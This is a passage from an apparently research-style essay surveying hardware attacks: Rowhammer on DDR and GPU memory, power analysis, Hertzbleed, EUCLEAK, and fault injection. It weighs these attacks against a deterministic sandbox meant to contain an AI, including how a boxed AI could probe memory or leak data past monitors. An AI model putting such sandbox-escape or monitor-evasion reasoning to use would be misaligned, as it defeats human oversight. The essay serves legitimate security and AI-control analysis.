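The other exploit gave an ordinary Linux program complete control of the computer by flipping a bit in the tables that record which parts of physical memory each program may use. The program couldn't read that bit directly, but it could detect the flip because some of its own memory addresses now returned different contents. Flips are mostly repeatable, so the same program, on the same machine, could first search memory it legitimately owned for weak cells and skip those that wouldn't help, before it touched anything that belonged to the system.

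On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien needed less than five minutes of hammering to cause a flip. They then installed the manufacturer's latest update to the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine, and at first thought this had fixed the problem. After almost 40 minutes, the flips came back. They guessed that the update had quietly increased the refresh rate.

Seaborn and Dullien suspect that manufacturers missed the danger because they thought of Rowhammer only as a reliability problem, one too awkward to exploit. Somebody had taken it seriously, since the new standard for low-power memory already included countermeasures, but apart from Kim and colleagues' paper, they found no public material that discussed security. The retrospective *RowHammer* calls it perhaps the first case in which a circuit-level failure became a practical and widespread security vulnerability, so there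 was little precedent for treating it as one.

### Defences inside the memory

Kim and colleagues had proposed a defence called PARA that keeps no records at all. Whenever a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability $p$. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no such refresh during $N$ activations is

$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)^{N}$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100{,}000$ this is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is negligible. But whoever chooses $p$ has to know how weak the chips are, and chips have become weaker. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, put the lowest known thresholds at about 10,000 activations for DDR4, the generation after DDR3, and 4,800 for the low-power memory used in phones. With a threshold of 10,000, the same setting would fail about 0.7% of the time in each refresh window, and an attacker could expect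 to succeed within seconds. (A larger $p$ would fix this, at some cost in speed.)

From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers mostly relied instead on Target Row Refresh, a defence built into the memory chips that detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. They keep its details secret. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers learned to divert its tracking with activity in other rows. According to Hu and colleagues, the first attack of this kind brought back bit flips on roughly 30% of DDR4 modules.

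Later attacks automated the search. *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, includes Blacksmith, a program that generates many hammering patterns and tries them on the memory. A theory of the hidden defence helps, but a program's trial and error can replace much of it.

Changes to the processor can also stop an attack for a time, even if the memory is no stronger. On two recent generations of Intel processors, the older methods that *ρHammer* (2025) used for comparison produced no bit flips. A different way of reading memory produced 892 flips in 38 seconds on one and 846 in 35 seconds on the other. An attacker could have used 61 of the flips on the first and 43 on the second. A defender who had tested those machines with the older methods would have had good but misleading evidence that they were safe.

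DDR5, the current generation for desktop computers, resisted Rowhammer for longer. Jattke measured two DDR5 devices and found their cells about as vulnerable as DDR4's, which suggests that the improvement comes from the defence around the cells. The DDR5 standard also offers an extra refresh feature that depends on the processor, but none of the three Intel and AMD processors Jattke tested used it.

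Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse engineered the DDR5 defences for the first time. They found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, scattered over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay in step with the refresh for thousands of consecutive intervals. Their attack, made public in September 2025, does this by correcting its timing as it runs. They tested 15 modules, all made by SK Hynix between late 2021 and late 2024, according to WhatPSU's *New Phoenix Rowhammer Attack Bypasses On-Die ECC in SK Hynix DDR5 Modules*. Jattke, a co-author, reports that they got past the defence on every SK Hynix device they tried.

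The Phoenix attack takes as little as 109 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025), and the error correction inside DDR5 chips doesn't stop it. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to take over a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory.

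The better defence did make discovery harder. Marazzi and colleagues used FPGA test boards, which Google had helped to develop, to work out their attack, and only then moved it to a normal PC. A researcher who had to do everything on the PC might have taken much longer or given up. But they did the bench work on modules in their own laboratory, and the finished attack needs only the PC. The effort was also modest. Phoenix grew out of a master's thesis, and ZenHammer, an earlier attack on computers with AMD processors, grew out of a bachelor's thesis, though both were done in a laboratory with a lot of Rowhammer experience and equipment.

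Memory already in use will stay vulnerable for years, because nobody can update it. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported that the researchers recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped the bit flips on their test systems.

### Graphics processors, where no test bench existed

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, usually a type called GDDR. Until 2025 nobody had shown Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, and there was no open test bench for this kind of memory. The GPU attacks are therefore the best evidence of what can be done with software alone.

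Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, had to work out nearly everything by running programs on the card. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how addresses correspond to rows, and even a privileged user can't look it up. They inferred the mapping from small differences in how long reads took. Similar measurements showed that the memory refreshes itself every 23 milliseconds. Their first, straightforward program was far too slow, reaching about an eighth of the possible number of activations. Spreading the work over many parallel threads brought it close to the hardware's limit.

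They tested three cards with ECC switched off, hammering four banks on each for 30 hours per bank, or five days per card. An RTX A6000, a workstation card, had eight bit flips. An A100 and an RTX 3080 had none. Flipping a bit took at least about 12,300 activations, similar to DDR4. Although flips were rare, a single one of the best-placed flips could cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to under 0.5%. This took up to 50 attempts per network, or about half an hour.

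Three attacks followed in the first half of 2026, all targeting the whole computer. Hu and colleagues' GDDRHammer covers 25 cards and reports that nearly every RTX A6000 among them is vulnerable. The attack averages 129 flips per bank, although a later paper lists it at 94.8. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the address spaces meant to keep programs apart. They write that these are a software abstraction and "fail to properly model physical characteristics of memory hardware". Tom's Hardware reported that GeForge, published at about the same time, produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000.

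Both attacks start with a bit flip in the graphics card's memory and end with access to the computer's main memory. The last step works only if the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off in default BIOS settings.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition. The IOMMU still lets the card write to some of its own driver's data, which the driver trusts. By corrupting this data, an ordinary program with access to the card could take over the computer with the IOMMU on. The team modified the driver on their own machine to learn how it arranges its memory, but the finished attack does not need the modification. Google paid them a $600 bounty for reporting it.

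All these attacks assumed that ECC was off. This assumption is realistic, because ECC slows the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, and GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA's main advice was to turn ECC on.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that this isn't enough. Earlier GPU attacks had spread their activations evenly over the rows meant to cause flips and the decoy rows meant to distract the defence. GPUThor concentrates them on the rows meant to cause flips. With ECC off, it caused between 18,000 and 94,000 flips in four banks on each of four cards, or 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte. A complete attack on the same cards took about a minute, including the search for a usable flip. With the older method it took between 7 minutes and 22 hours, and the search usually took up most of that time.

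| Attack | Cards tested | Bit flips | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, A100, RTX 3080 | 8 in four banks, all on the A6000 | Off | Not involved |
| GDDRHammer | 25 cards from two generations | 129 per bank on average | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Off | On |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 4,500 to 23,600 per bank | Off; also on for the A6000 | On, or off in one variant |

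With so many flips, several sometimes fall close together, which lets the attack get past ECC. ECC on these cards works on 16 bytes at a time. It can repair one wrong bit, and detect but not repair two. Three wrong bits can look exactly like one, in which case the card flips a fourth bit that was correct, records a routine correction, and continues with corrupted data.

On the one card where the team could enable ECC, about a day of hammering per bank produced 94 detected errors and one silent one. The silent error was enough to take over the computer even with the IOMMU on. Some detected errors were also usable with the IOMMU off, because the card keeps working for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it, which is long enough for the attack.

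An attacker can make the search for these combinations harder to notice by taking longer over it. Each detected error stops everything running on the card until someone resets it, and after the ninth in one bank the card reports itself as defective. On the A6000, a search that tolerated these errors took 18 hours, and a more careful search that avoided them took four days. After either search, the attack itself takes less than two minutes. Even during the careful search, the card counts the errors it corrects, which could warn an operator. But any user can read that counter, and GPUThor shows that an attacker can use either the counter or the slight delay caused by updating it to tell when a flip has happened.

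GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards that had newer generations of GDDR6, the related GDDR6X, or HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. Nobody has yet published a successful attack on a GPU with HBM. That may be because of better defences or because researchers have put less effort into attacking it. The experience with DDR5 is a reason not to rely on a negative result for long.

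### What discovery and use each took

The answers to the six questions differ a good deal between discovery and use. In the table, "use" includes searching the target for weak cells.

| Question | Discovery | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | FPGA boards and a heat chamber in 2014; only the card and its host computer for GPUHammer | The target computer |
| Cost | A university test bench, or a workstation graphics card | Computing time |
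| Duration | Days of testing per module or card, plus the time to develop the method | About a minute for GPUThor without ECC; four days and two minutes with it |
| Number of devices | 129 modules in 2014; three cards for GPUHammer | One |
| Access | The researchers' own hardware, or a rented card | Permission to run an ordinary program |
| Visible trace | None near a later target | Heavy memory traffic, possible crashes, and error counts where ECC is on |

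Attackers sometimes need less access than the access row lists. Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) note in *Thunderhammer* that researchers have also caused flips from JavaScript on a web page and by sending traffic over a network. Their own method uses a malicious device plugged into a Thunderbolt port. An attacker may therefore not need permission to install anything, although causing a flip from a web page is much easier than controlling where it lands.

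Renting hardware weakens the distinction between the laboratory and the target. Three of GPUThor's four cards belonged to a cloud company, and the team hammered each for four days. They couldn't find out who had made the memory, but they didn't need to know. From the outside, the experiment looked like ordinary heavy use of a graphics card.

At least the search for weak cells has to happen on the target, where a safety model might detect it. GPUThor cut that search to about six seconds on the most vulnerable card. ECC raised it back to days, which is probably the strongest reason so far to think an operator could notice, provided the operator has turned ECC on and somebody reads the error counts.

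A computation can therefore be an experiment by itself, at least for characterisation and use, which is a problem for Dalrymple's deterministic sandbox. Denying the AI a clock would hinder the newer attacks, which rely on fine timing to map the memory or to keep in step with the refresh. But the simplest search in Seaborn and Dullien's work needed no clock, because it picked memory locations at random and looked for changed bits. On vulnerable memory, the output of such a program would depend on which cells were weak, and the machine would no longer be deterministic. Dalrymple also specified error-correcting memory, which would have blocked every GPU attack before GPUThor and made GPUThor much slower.

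The evidence is weaker for discovery from scratch. GPUHammer had no test bench for its kind of memory, but it built on a decade of research on other kinds. That research had shown that the effect existed, roughly how many activations it took, and that memory chips contain hidden defences worth trying to get around. The work continued even though the first attempts produced no flips. An experimenter who had never heard of Rowhammer would have had far less reason to spend days reading the same rows, unless an accidental flip had already revealed the effect.

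## Power analysis and the price of measuring a chip

Rowhammer needs no instrument, because its effects can be read from the memory itself. Power draw doesn't normally appear in a program's data, so an attacker usually has to attach an instrument to the chip to measure it. That measurement might be detectable with a coarse model, at least if the instrument is expensive or hard to get.

### Why the current depends on the data

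Almost all modern chips use CMOS circuits, in which transistors work in pairs. One transistor connects a wire to the supply voltage and the other connects it to ground. To change the wire from 0 to 1, the circuit has to charge the wire's small capacitance from the supply, and changing it back drains the charge away. A wire that keeps its value draws hardly any current. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, in *PLATYPUS*, give the total power as

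$$P = \alpha C V^2 F + I_{sc} V + I_{leak} V$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that a wire switches, $C$ the capacitance, $V$ the supply voltage and $F$ the clock frequency. The other two terms cover the current that slips through while both transistors of a pair briefly conduct, and a steady leakage. The first term is much the largest, and $\alpha$ depends on the data. If a chip replaces the byte 00001111 with 00001110, one bit switches. If it replaces the same byte with 11110000, all eight do. So any circuit that nobody has specifically designed to hide the difference has a power draw that depends on its data.

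Attackers mostly use two rough approximations of a chip's power consumption. The *Hamming distance* is the number of bits that change from one value to the next, and the *Hamming weight* is the number of 1s in a value. Neither is accurate for a real chip, but an attacker only needs a prediction that is somewhat better than chance.

### Reading one trace, and averaging a thousand

Kocher (1998) announced in June that his team had tried power analysis on many smart cards and that every one was vulnerable. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, gave the full account in 1999. The measurement uses a small resistor, of 50 ohms for example, in series with the chip's power supply. Dividing the voltage across the resistor by its resistance gives the current. Sampling a one-millisecond computation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points.

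Sometimes one trace is enough for an attack, which is called simple power analysis. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), then a very common cipher, scrambles its input in 16 rounds, and a smart card's trace shows all 16. A higher-resolution trace also shows differences between individual instructions. This makes programs insecure if their sequence of steps depends on the key. For example, a straightforward program for RSA, a widely used public-key system, goes through the secret key bit by bit, squaring a number for every bit and doing an additional multiplication if the bit is 1. If squaring and multiplying look different in the trace, an attacker can read the key from it.

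Programmers can usually prevent this by making the steps the same for every key. The values still differ, though, and differential power analysis uses statistics to extract them. The attacker records many encryptions and guesses six bits of the DES key, which together with each output predict one bit inside the chip. The attacker then sorts the traces by the predicted bit and subtracts one average from the other:

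$$\Delta[j] = \overline{T[j]}_{\text{bit}=1} - \overline{T[j]}_{\text{bit}=0}$$

Here $T[j]$ is the current at moment $j$. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. If the guess is right, the difference has a spike wherever the chip handles that bit. Six bits have only 64 possible values, and eight such groups give 48 of the key's 56 bits. The attacker can find the last eight by trying all 256 combinations. Trying every DES key would take up to 72 quadrillion attempts.

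In one example, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. In another, a thousand traces were enough to make the spike clear.

The method also requires little knowledge of the chip. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance when the chip handles the bit, because the spike appears at that moment. Kocher and colleagues also used power measurements to work out unknown algorithms, by testing hypotheses about what a device was computing. They had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Once somebody has discovered the general effect, characterising a new product can be close to automatic.

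### How many traces a key costs

Correlation analysis, a later refinement, uses the predicted power draw instead of a single bit. In *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) explains the method for AES, which replaced DES. The shortest AES key has 16 bytes. Early in the computation, the chip combines each key byte with a byte of input and looks up the result in a fixed substitution table. An attacker who knows the inputs guesses one key byte, computes what the table would return for each input, and uses the Hamming weight of that value as the predicted power. The attacker then correlates these predictions with the measured current at every moment in the traces. The guess with the strongest correlation is most likely right.

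Each byte has 256 possible values, so the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys at a billion a second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. The substitution table is meant to make the cipher hard to analyse mathematically, but it helps the attacker here. Changing one input bit can affect every output bit, so a nearly right guess predicts the power about as badly as any other wrong guess, and the right one stands out.

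Stefan Mangard, a co-author of a standard textbook on the subject, has a rule for the number of traces this takes:

$$n = 3 + 8\left(\frac{z}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

The correlation for the right guess is $r$, and the attacker chooses $z$ according to how sure they want to be. The rule compares two estimated correlations, one whose true value is $r$ and one whose true value is zero. Half the logarithm in the formula converts each estimate into a nearly normal quantity with variance $1/(n-3)$, so the difference between the two has variance $2/(n-3)$. Setting the expected difference to $z$ standard deviations and solving for $n$ gives the rule.

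Suppose the correlation is 0.1, which is weak, and $z$ is 3.72, which makes the right guess 99.99% likely to beat any particular wrong one. The logarithm is 0.2007, and

$$n = 3 + 8\left(\frac{3.72}{0.2007}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}750$$

At 100 traces a second, recording them takes less than half a minute, and the same traces serve for all 16 bytes. (Each byte has 255 wrong guesses, so the chance that at least one of them wins is up to about 2.5%.) Weaker correlations cost more:

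| Correlation | Traces | Time at 100 traces a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 28 seconds |
| 0.05 | 11,000 | Just under 2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 277,000 | 46 minutes |
| 0.001 | 27.7 million | 3.2 days |

Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces an attack needs, and Nagpal adds that doubling the noise variance doubles that number. A chip designer can therefore slow the attack by weakening the signal or adding noise. Kocher and colleagues point out that these measures generally can't reduce the signal to zero, so an attacker with enough traces still succeeds. An effect's small size is thus a poor reason to leave it out of a safety model if someone can repeat the measurement a million times.

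A designer can also limit how many useful measurements an attacker can collect. Kocher and colleagues suggest counting how often a device uses a key, or scrambling the key between uses so that an attacker can't combine traces from different transactions. A cap on uses limits a single coarse quantity, like Dalrymple's 80-decibel rule for protecting hearing, but setting the cap requires knowing how much each use can reveal. Kocher and colleagues mention a variant of their method that found DES keys in fewer than 15 traces from most smart cards, so a cap of a thousand uses would not have protected those cards.

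Attacks that need so few traces usually depend on profiling. The attacker first records traces from a similar device with a known key to learn what the current looks like for each value the chip can process, and then records the target. Profiling takes many traces, but they all come from a device the attacker owns, so the defender can't observe most of the experiment.

### What the instruments have cost

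Well-equipped laboratories in 1999 had instruments that took over a billion samples a second. Most attacks on smart cards didn't need that speed, since the card in one trace from Kocher and colleagues ran at about 3.6 million clock cycles a second. They cite a mail-order catalogue from February 1999 that sold a device that could take 20 million samples a second and send them to a PC. It cost less than $400, or nearly $800 in today's money.

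An attacker can now buy equipment made for power analysis. ChipWhisperer, a family of circuit boards with open designs and software, records power traces and can also disturb a chip's power supply. NewAE Technology's *The ChipWhisperer Series* lists the Nano at $60, the Lite at $360, the Husky at $630 and the HuskyPlus at $1,100. All four cost far less than €10,000, the upper limit of the cheapest band in ENISA's rating scheme.

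They can be this cheap because they sample in step with the target's own clock. An ordinary oscilloscope runs on a separate clock, so it has to sample much faster to catch the same moment in every trace. According to ChipWhisperer's *Overview and Comparison*, sampling in step lets attacks succeed at much lower sample rates.

The $60 price is a little misleading because the Nano comes with a practice chip on the same board, and ChipWhisperer warns that the board's limitations matter most against targets from other makers. A commercial product may also have countermeasures, a faster clock, or a supply line that is hard to reach. For a simple attack on a real device, a more realistic price for the instrument is a few hundred dollars, and the attacker's time probably costs more. The skill is fairly easy to learn. Mooney taught a course at the Georgia Institute of Technology from Mangard's 2007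 textbook (*Power Analysis Part I*, 2025), and NewAE Technology sells its cheapest board to people who want to teach themselves.

A coarse model that tracked purchases could in principle pick out a ChipWhisperer, because few people buy one for anything other than side-channel or fault attacks. A resistor and a second-hand oscilloscope can measure the same current, but buying them would be much harder to pick out.

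### A processor that measures itself

The attack in *PLATYPUS*, made public in November 2020, required no purchase of measuring equipment because Intel's processors already contained energy counters, which help them stay within their power and heat limits. On Linux, any program could read these counters. Intel documented an update interval of one millisecond, but Lipp and colleagues found that the counter for the processor cores updated every 50 microseconds, or 20,000 times a second.

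That is still far slower than a processor, which completes billions of cycles a second, so a single reading can't isolate one step of an encryption. Lipp and colleagues therefore added up the energy of many calls to an encryption routine in each trace. The routine ran inside an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors encrypt and shield even from the operating system.

They first ran the attack with little other activity in the measurements, with each trace covering 16,384 calls that encrypted 16 kilobytes each. They ran it again under what they call real-world conditions, with each trace covering 64 calls of 4 megabytes each. We can also use their figures to check Mangard's rule. They report correlations of 0.018 and 0.0053 for all 16 bytes of the cipher's state together. If the bytes contribute equally, the correlations for a single byte are a quarter as large.

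| | Little noise | Real-world conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that Mangard's rule predicts | 1.3 million | 15.6 million |
| Traces recorded | 2 million | 16 million |
| Time | 26 hours | 277 hours |
| Key bytes recovered | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

Trying every combination of the four missing bytes takes negligible time. The rule works well here, even though the measuring instrument is a power-saving feature and the target is a large modern processor. A similar attack recovered 15 bytes of a key inside the Linux kernel in 50 hours. An earlier team with physical access and an electromagnetic probe spent 17 days recording traces to break the same kind of encryption on an Intel processor, so the built-in counter was arguably the better instrument.

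However, each trace covers more than 250 megabytes of encrypted data, so the 26-hour attack made the victim encrypt over 500 terabytes, and the 277-hour attack about four petabytes. Lipp and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is practical depends on the target. An operator who looked at the workload would have a good chance of noticing the heavy encryption, but would see nothing connecting it to power measurement.

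Older Intel processors, of the Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge generations, leaked less because they estimated their energy use instead of measuring it. On the Ivy Bridge machine that Lipp and colleagues tested, the counters still revealed which instructions ran, but not the data they processed. Replacing the estimate with a measurement gave software access to physical effects that the estimate had left out.

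Intel responded with an update that makes the reported energy depend less on the data while SGX is in use, and Linux stopped ordinary programs from reading the counters.

### When power becomes time

Restricting access to the power counters didn't remove the effect. In *Hertzbleed*, made public in June 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found that power differences also show up as differences in speed.

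A processor under heavy load lowers its clock frequency to stay within its power limit. Processing data with more 1s takes more power, so the processor spends more time at the lower frequency. Wang and colleagues had one Intel processor repeat the same instructions on values with 16, 32 or 48 1s. In each case the clock moved between 4.3 and 4.4 billion cycles a second, and it stayed at the lower speed longer when the values had more 1s. The same program then takes longer to run, and anyone who can time its answer can observe the delay.

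Since the 1990s, programmers have defended cryptographic software against timing attacks by writing it so that the number of clock cycles never depends on the secret. This works only if every cycle takes the same time. Wang and colleagues attacked two such programs, Cloudflare's and Microsoft's implementations of a key-exchange method called SIKE. With specially chosen inputs, a single key bit could determine whether the rest of the computation worked on ordinary numbers or on zeros. Zeros take less power, so the processor ran faster. Without optimising the attack or having access to power measurements, Wang and colleagues recovered complete keys over a network in 36 hours from Cloudflare's program and 89 hours from Microsoft's.

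The effect is harder to use elsewhere. The frequency depends on the total power over millions of cycles, so the attacker needs a way to make one secret bit change thousands of operations, and SIKE happened to provide one. The processor also has to be busy enough to reach its limit. For some instructions, Wang and colleagues saw no difference until they ran extra work in the background.

Even so, these two attacks weaken the reason *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* gives for excluding power draw, that measuring it generally requires physical access or proximity. Most power attacks still require one or the other, but two exceptions had been published by the time the paper appeared in 2023, and in the second the attacker only had to send requests and time the replies.

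### A flaw that certifiers missed

In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a security laboratory, published an attack called EUCLEAK on security chips made by Infineon. The best-known product affected was the YubiKey 5, a small device people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. Each holds a secret key that is never supposed to leave it. Roche recovered the key, which allowed him to clone the device.

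He measured the magnetic field just above the chip instead of the current in its supply line. A changing current produces a changing field, which induces a voltage in a tiny loop of wire held nearby. Holding a probe half a millimetre wide against a chip is very different from picking up its signals across a room. The resulting traces need the same kind of statistical analysis as power traces. They showed that Infineon's code for one step of the signature calculation took slightly varying amounts of time.

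Roche's equipment cost roughly $11,000, near the top of ENISA's cheapest band. An attacker has to open the device but needs only a few minutes of measurement. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports an official severity score of 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk, and notes that the attacker may also need the owner's user name, password or PIN.

Finding the flaw took far longer than the measurement. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes it as a two-year research project with many dead ends. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluators had proper laboratories, and their job included looking for side channels.

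This history supports both sides of the argument. An expert took two years to find the EUCLEAK flaw, which supports the view that a published attack has a lot of hidden preparation behind it. But many competent people had checked these chips and concluded that they were secure, so a safety model based on the best available knowledge would have included the same mistake. The discovery also applied to many products, because Infineon had used the same code in many of its chips.

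Repeating the work is also much easier than doing it first. In late 2024 a client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK, and Kondziela, who worked on the reproduction, had two weeks. The team had no time to order a commercial probe, so they made one from thin coaxial cable and supported it with a copper tube from a discarded heating part. They used a relay and a short wire to imitate the finger touch that the device requires before it signs anything. They captured the signal that Roche had described, including the features that leak the key, but ran out of time before they could record it cleanly enough to extract the key.

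The replication was a partial success. It cost more than the home-made parts suggest, because it also needed an oscilloscope and microscopes, which NCC Group already had. But a model that tracked orders of specialised probes would not have detected the replication. Infineon has since fixed the code, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

### Possession of the device, or code running on it

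These attacks require the attacker to hold the device or run code on it, and someone in that position often has easier options. For example, a thief with a YubiKey and its PIN can log in without cloning it. A clone only helps if the thief returns the original before the owner misses it, which is probably one reason for the medium severity score.

The objection holds for most crime. Stealing a device, opening it and putting it back are ordinary physical events, and a coarse model could track them without modeling any electronics. The objection doesn't cover profiling, since an attacker can buy an identical device and study it for as long as necessary.

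The objection that the attacker already controls the machine is weaker for software attacks. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* lists the ways an attacker could misuse the energy counters. In one, the attacker uses a program without special privileges to infer secrets from another program, possibly on a different processor core. In another, the attacker uses such a program to infer what the operating system's kernel is processing. These attacks crossed the boundary that is supposed to separate running code on a shared machine from controlling it.

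Dalrymple's deterministic sandbox does better against power analysis than against Rowhammer. A program inside it can't read an energy counter, because the reading would vary from run to run. It can't notice its own slowdowns either, because it has no clock. So the sandbox would probably stop an AI from running either experiment while it plans. But Dalrymple designed it to keep information about the world from reaching the AI, and Hertzbleed leaks information out. Anyone outside who can send the AI inputs and time its answers can still learn something about the data it is processing.

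## Fault injection and the price of disturbing a chip

Unlike power analysis, fault injection disturbs a chip's computation. Corrupting the computation in a useful way sometimes takes much better equipment, but researchers have also done it with a camera flash, a desk lamp or a cigarette lighter, and in a few cases with software alone.

### How a circuit stores a wrong value

A processor works in steps, timed by a clock. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers capture whatever voltages have reached their inputs. The captured values then travel through the next stretch of logic, and the results have to arrive before the following tick:

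$$T \ge t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $T$ is the time between ticks, $t_{\text{out}}$ is how long a register takes to output its value, $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the delay along the slowest path, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how long the input must be steady before the tick. If the right-hand side is too large, the register may capture an unfinished result. That result still consists of 0s and 1s, so the rest of the chip treats it as valid.

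Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply lengthens $t_{\text{logic}}$. Disturbing the clock can shorten $T$. Suppose the ticks are 1 nanosecond apart and the slowest signals take 0.9 nanoseconds to arrive. A dip that slows the circuit by 15% raises this to 1.035 nanoseconds, so those signals miss the tick. Signals on shorter paths still arrive in time, so the chip may keep running with a single wrong number.

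Light acts directly on a chip's transistors. Photons with enough energy free electrons in the silicon, so a transistor that should be off conducts. An electromagnetic pulse induces unwanted voltages in the chip's wires. A defence against one physical effect can fail against another. Masking, for example, splits each secret into random shares so that power measurements reveal little. Mishra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2024) compromised masked software by aiming electromagnetic pulses at the bus, the set of wires between a processor and its memory, which caused errors in memory addresses.

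### One wrong signature gives away the key

A wrong number is often just a malfunction, but in RSA it can reveal the private key, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*.

An RSA key is built from two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$. Their product $N$ and a number $e$ are public. To sign a message $x$, a device raises $x$ to a secret power $d$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by $N$. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power $e$ and again taking the remainder, which should give back $x$. Finding $d$ from the public numbers appears to require factoring $N$.

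Most devices take a shortcut based on the Chinese remainder theorem. They compute the signature's remainder for $p$ and its remainder for $q$ separately, then combine the two, which is about four times faster. If a fault spoils only one of the two calculations, the faulty signature $\hat{S}$ is still right for one prime and wrong for the other. The greatest common divisor

$$\gcd(\hat{S}^{e} - x,\ N)$$

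is then the prime for which the signature is right.

Tiny numbers show how this works. Let $p = 11$ and $q = 13$, so that $N = 143$, and let $e = 7$ and the message be 5. The device computes the remainders 4 (for 11) and 8 (for 13), and combines them into the correct signature, 125. Now suppose a fault flips one bit and turns the 8 into a 9. The device combines 4 and 9 into 48 and sends that out. The attacker raises 48 to the 7th power, which leaves a remainder of 126 after division by 143, and subtracts the message to get 121:

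$$\gcd(48^7 - 5,\ 143) = \gcd(121,\ 143) = 11$$

Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, 13, and the two primes give the secret exponent. A computer can find a greatest common divisor almost instantly, even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

The original attack also needed a correct signature on the same message. In the example, the difference between 125 and 48 is 77, which also shares the factor 11 with 143. The expanded version of the paper, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), credits Arjen Lenstra with noticing that the message can replace the correct signature.

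The kind and number of errors don't matter, as long as they affect only one of the two calculations. Those calculations take up nearly all of the signing time, so even an imprecisely timed fault has a good chance of working. Boneh and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty RSA signatures without the shortcut, and about 10,000 faulty runs for Schnorr's identification protocol, another system they studied.

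Their simplest defence is to have the device check each signature before releasing it. In the example, the check gives 126 instead of 5, so the device would withhold the faulty signature. The check works whether voltage, light or heat caused the fault, so the designer doesn't have to model any of them. This is one of the better arguments for defending a device at the digital level, although an attacker who can cause a second fault might make the device skip the check.

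When the expanded paper came out, Boneh and colleagues knew of no published test of the attack on real hardware. They also thought causing useful faults would probably cost more than it was worth, because most smart cards have sensors to detect tampering.

### A flash, a lamp and a lighter

That estimate did not last long. *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (Skorobogatov and Anderson, 2002) describes an attack carried out on a very small equipment budget, with a $30 second-hand camera flash duct-taped to a microscope. The target was a common microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) with 68 bytes of SRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit in a loop of transistors that hold one another in one of two states. Light that makes the right transistor conduct switches the loop to the other state.

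They could set or clear any bit they chose by narrowing the beam with aluminium foil. They also flipped the cells one after another to find where each address lay on the chip, so the same flash was enough for characterisation. An $8 laser pointer on a motorised stage gave the same results, and they estimated it could deliver up to 100 flashes a second.

The $30 doesn't include the microscope, which magnified 1,500 times and was part of a probing station for testing chips. Skorobogatov and Anderson also had to remove the chip's packaging. Still, the attack was far cheaper than people had reason to expect. They also carried out the RSA attack on a smart card, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from giving details. In an earlier draft, they mention that the attack worked on at least one card then on the market.

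Engineers had used lasers since the 1960s to imitate the effects of radiation on electronics, and had published a lot about it. But Skorobogatov and Anderson found nothing about using light to control what a chip does. The effect had gone unused for this purpose for more than three decades, apparently because the people who studied it were interested in reliability. The same thing happened with Rowhammer, for a shorter time.

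Govindavajhala and Appel, whose lamp defeated the Java type checker, needed even less precision. They first considered other ways to cause memory errors. Alpha particles from a smoke detector would not get through the packaging, and few attackers have a particle accelerator. A neutron source like those used in oil exploration would very likely work, but access to one is regulated. So they opened a PC and pointed a 50-watt bulb at the memory.

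A successful attack took about a minute of heating. In about 15 attempts against IBM's version of Java, the attack succeeded at roughly the predicted rate of 71%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

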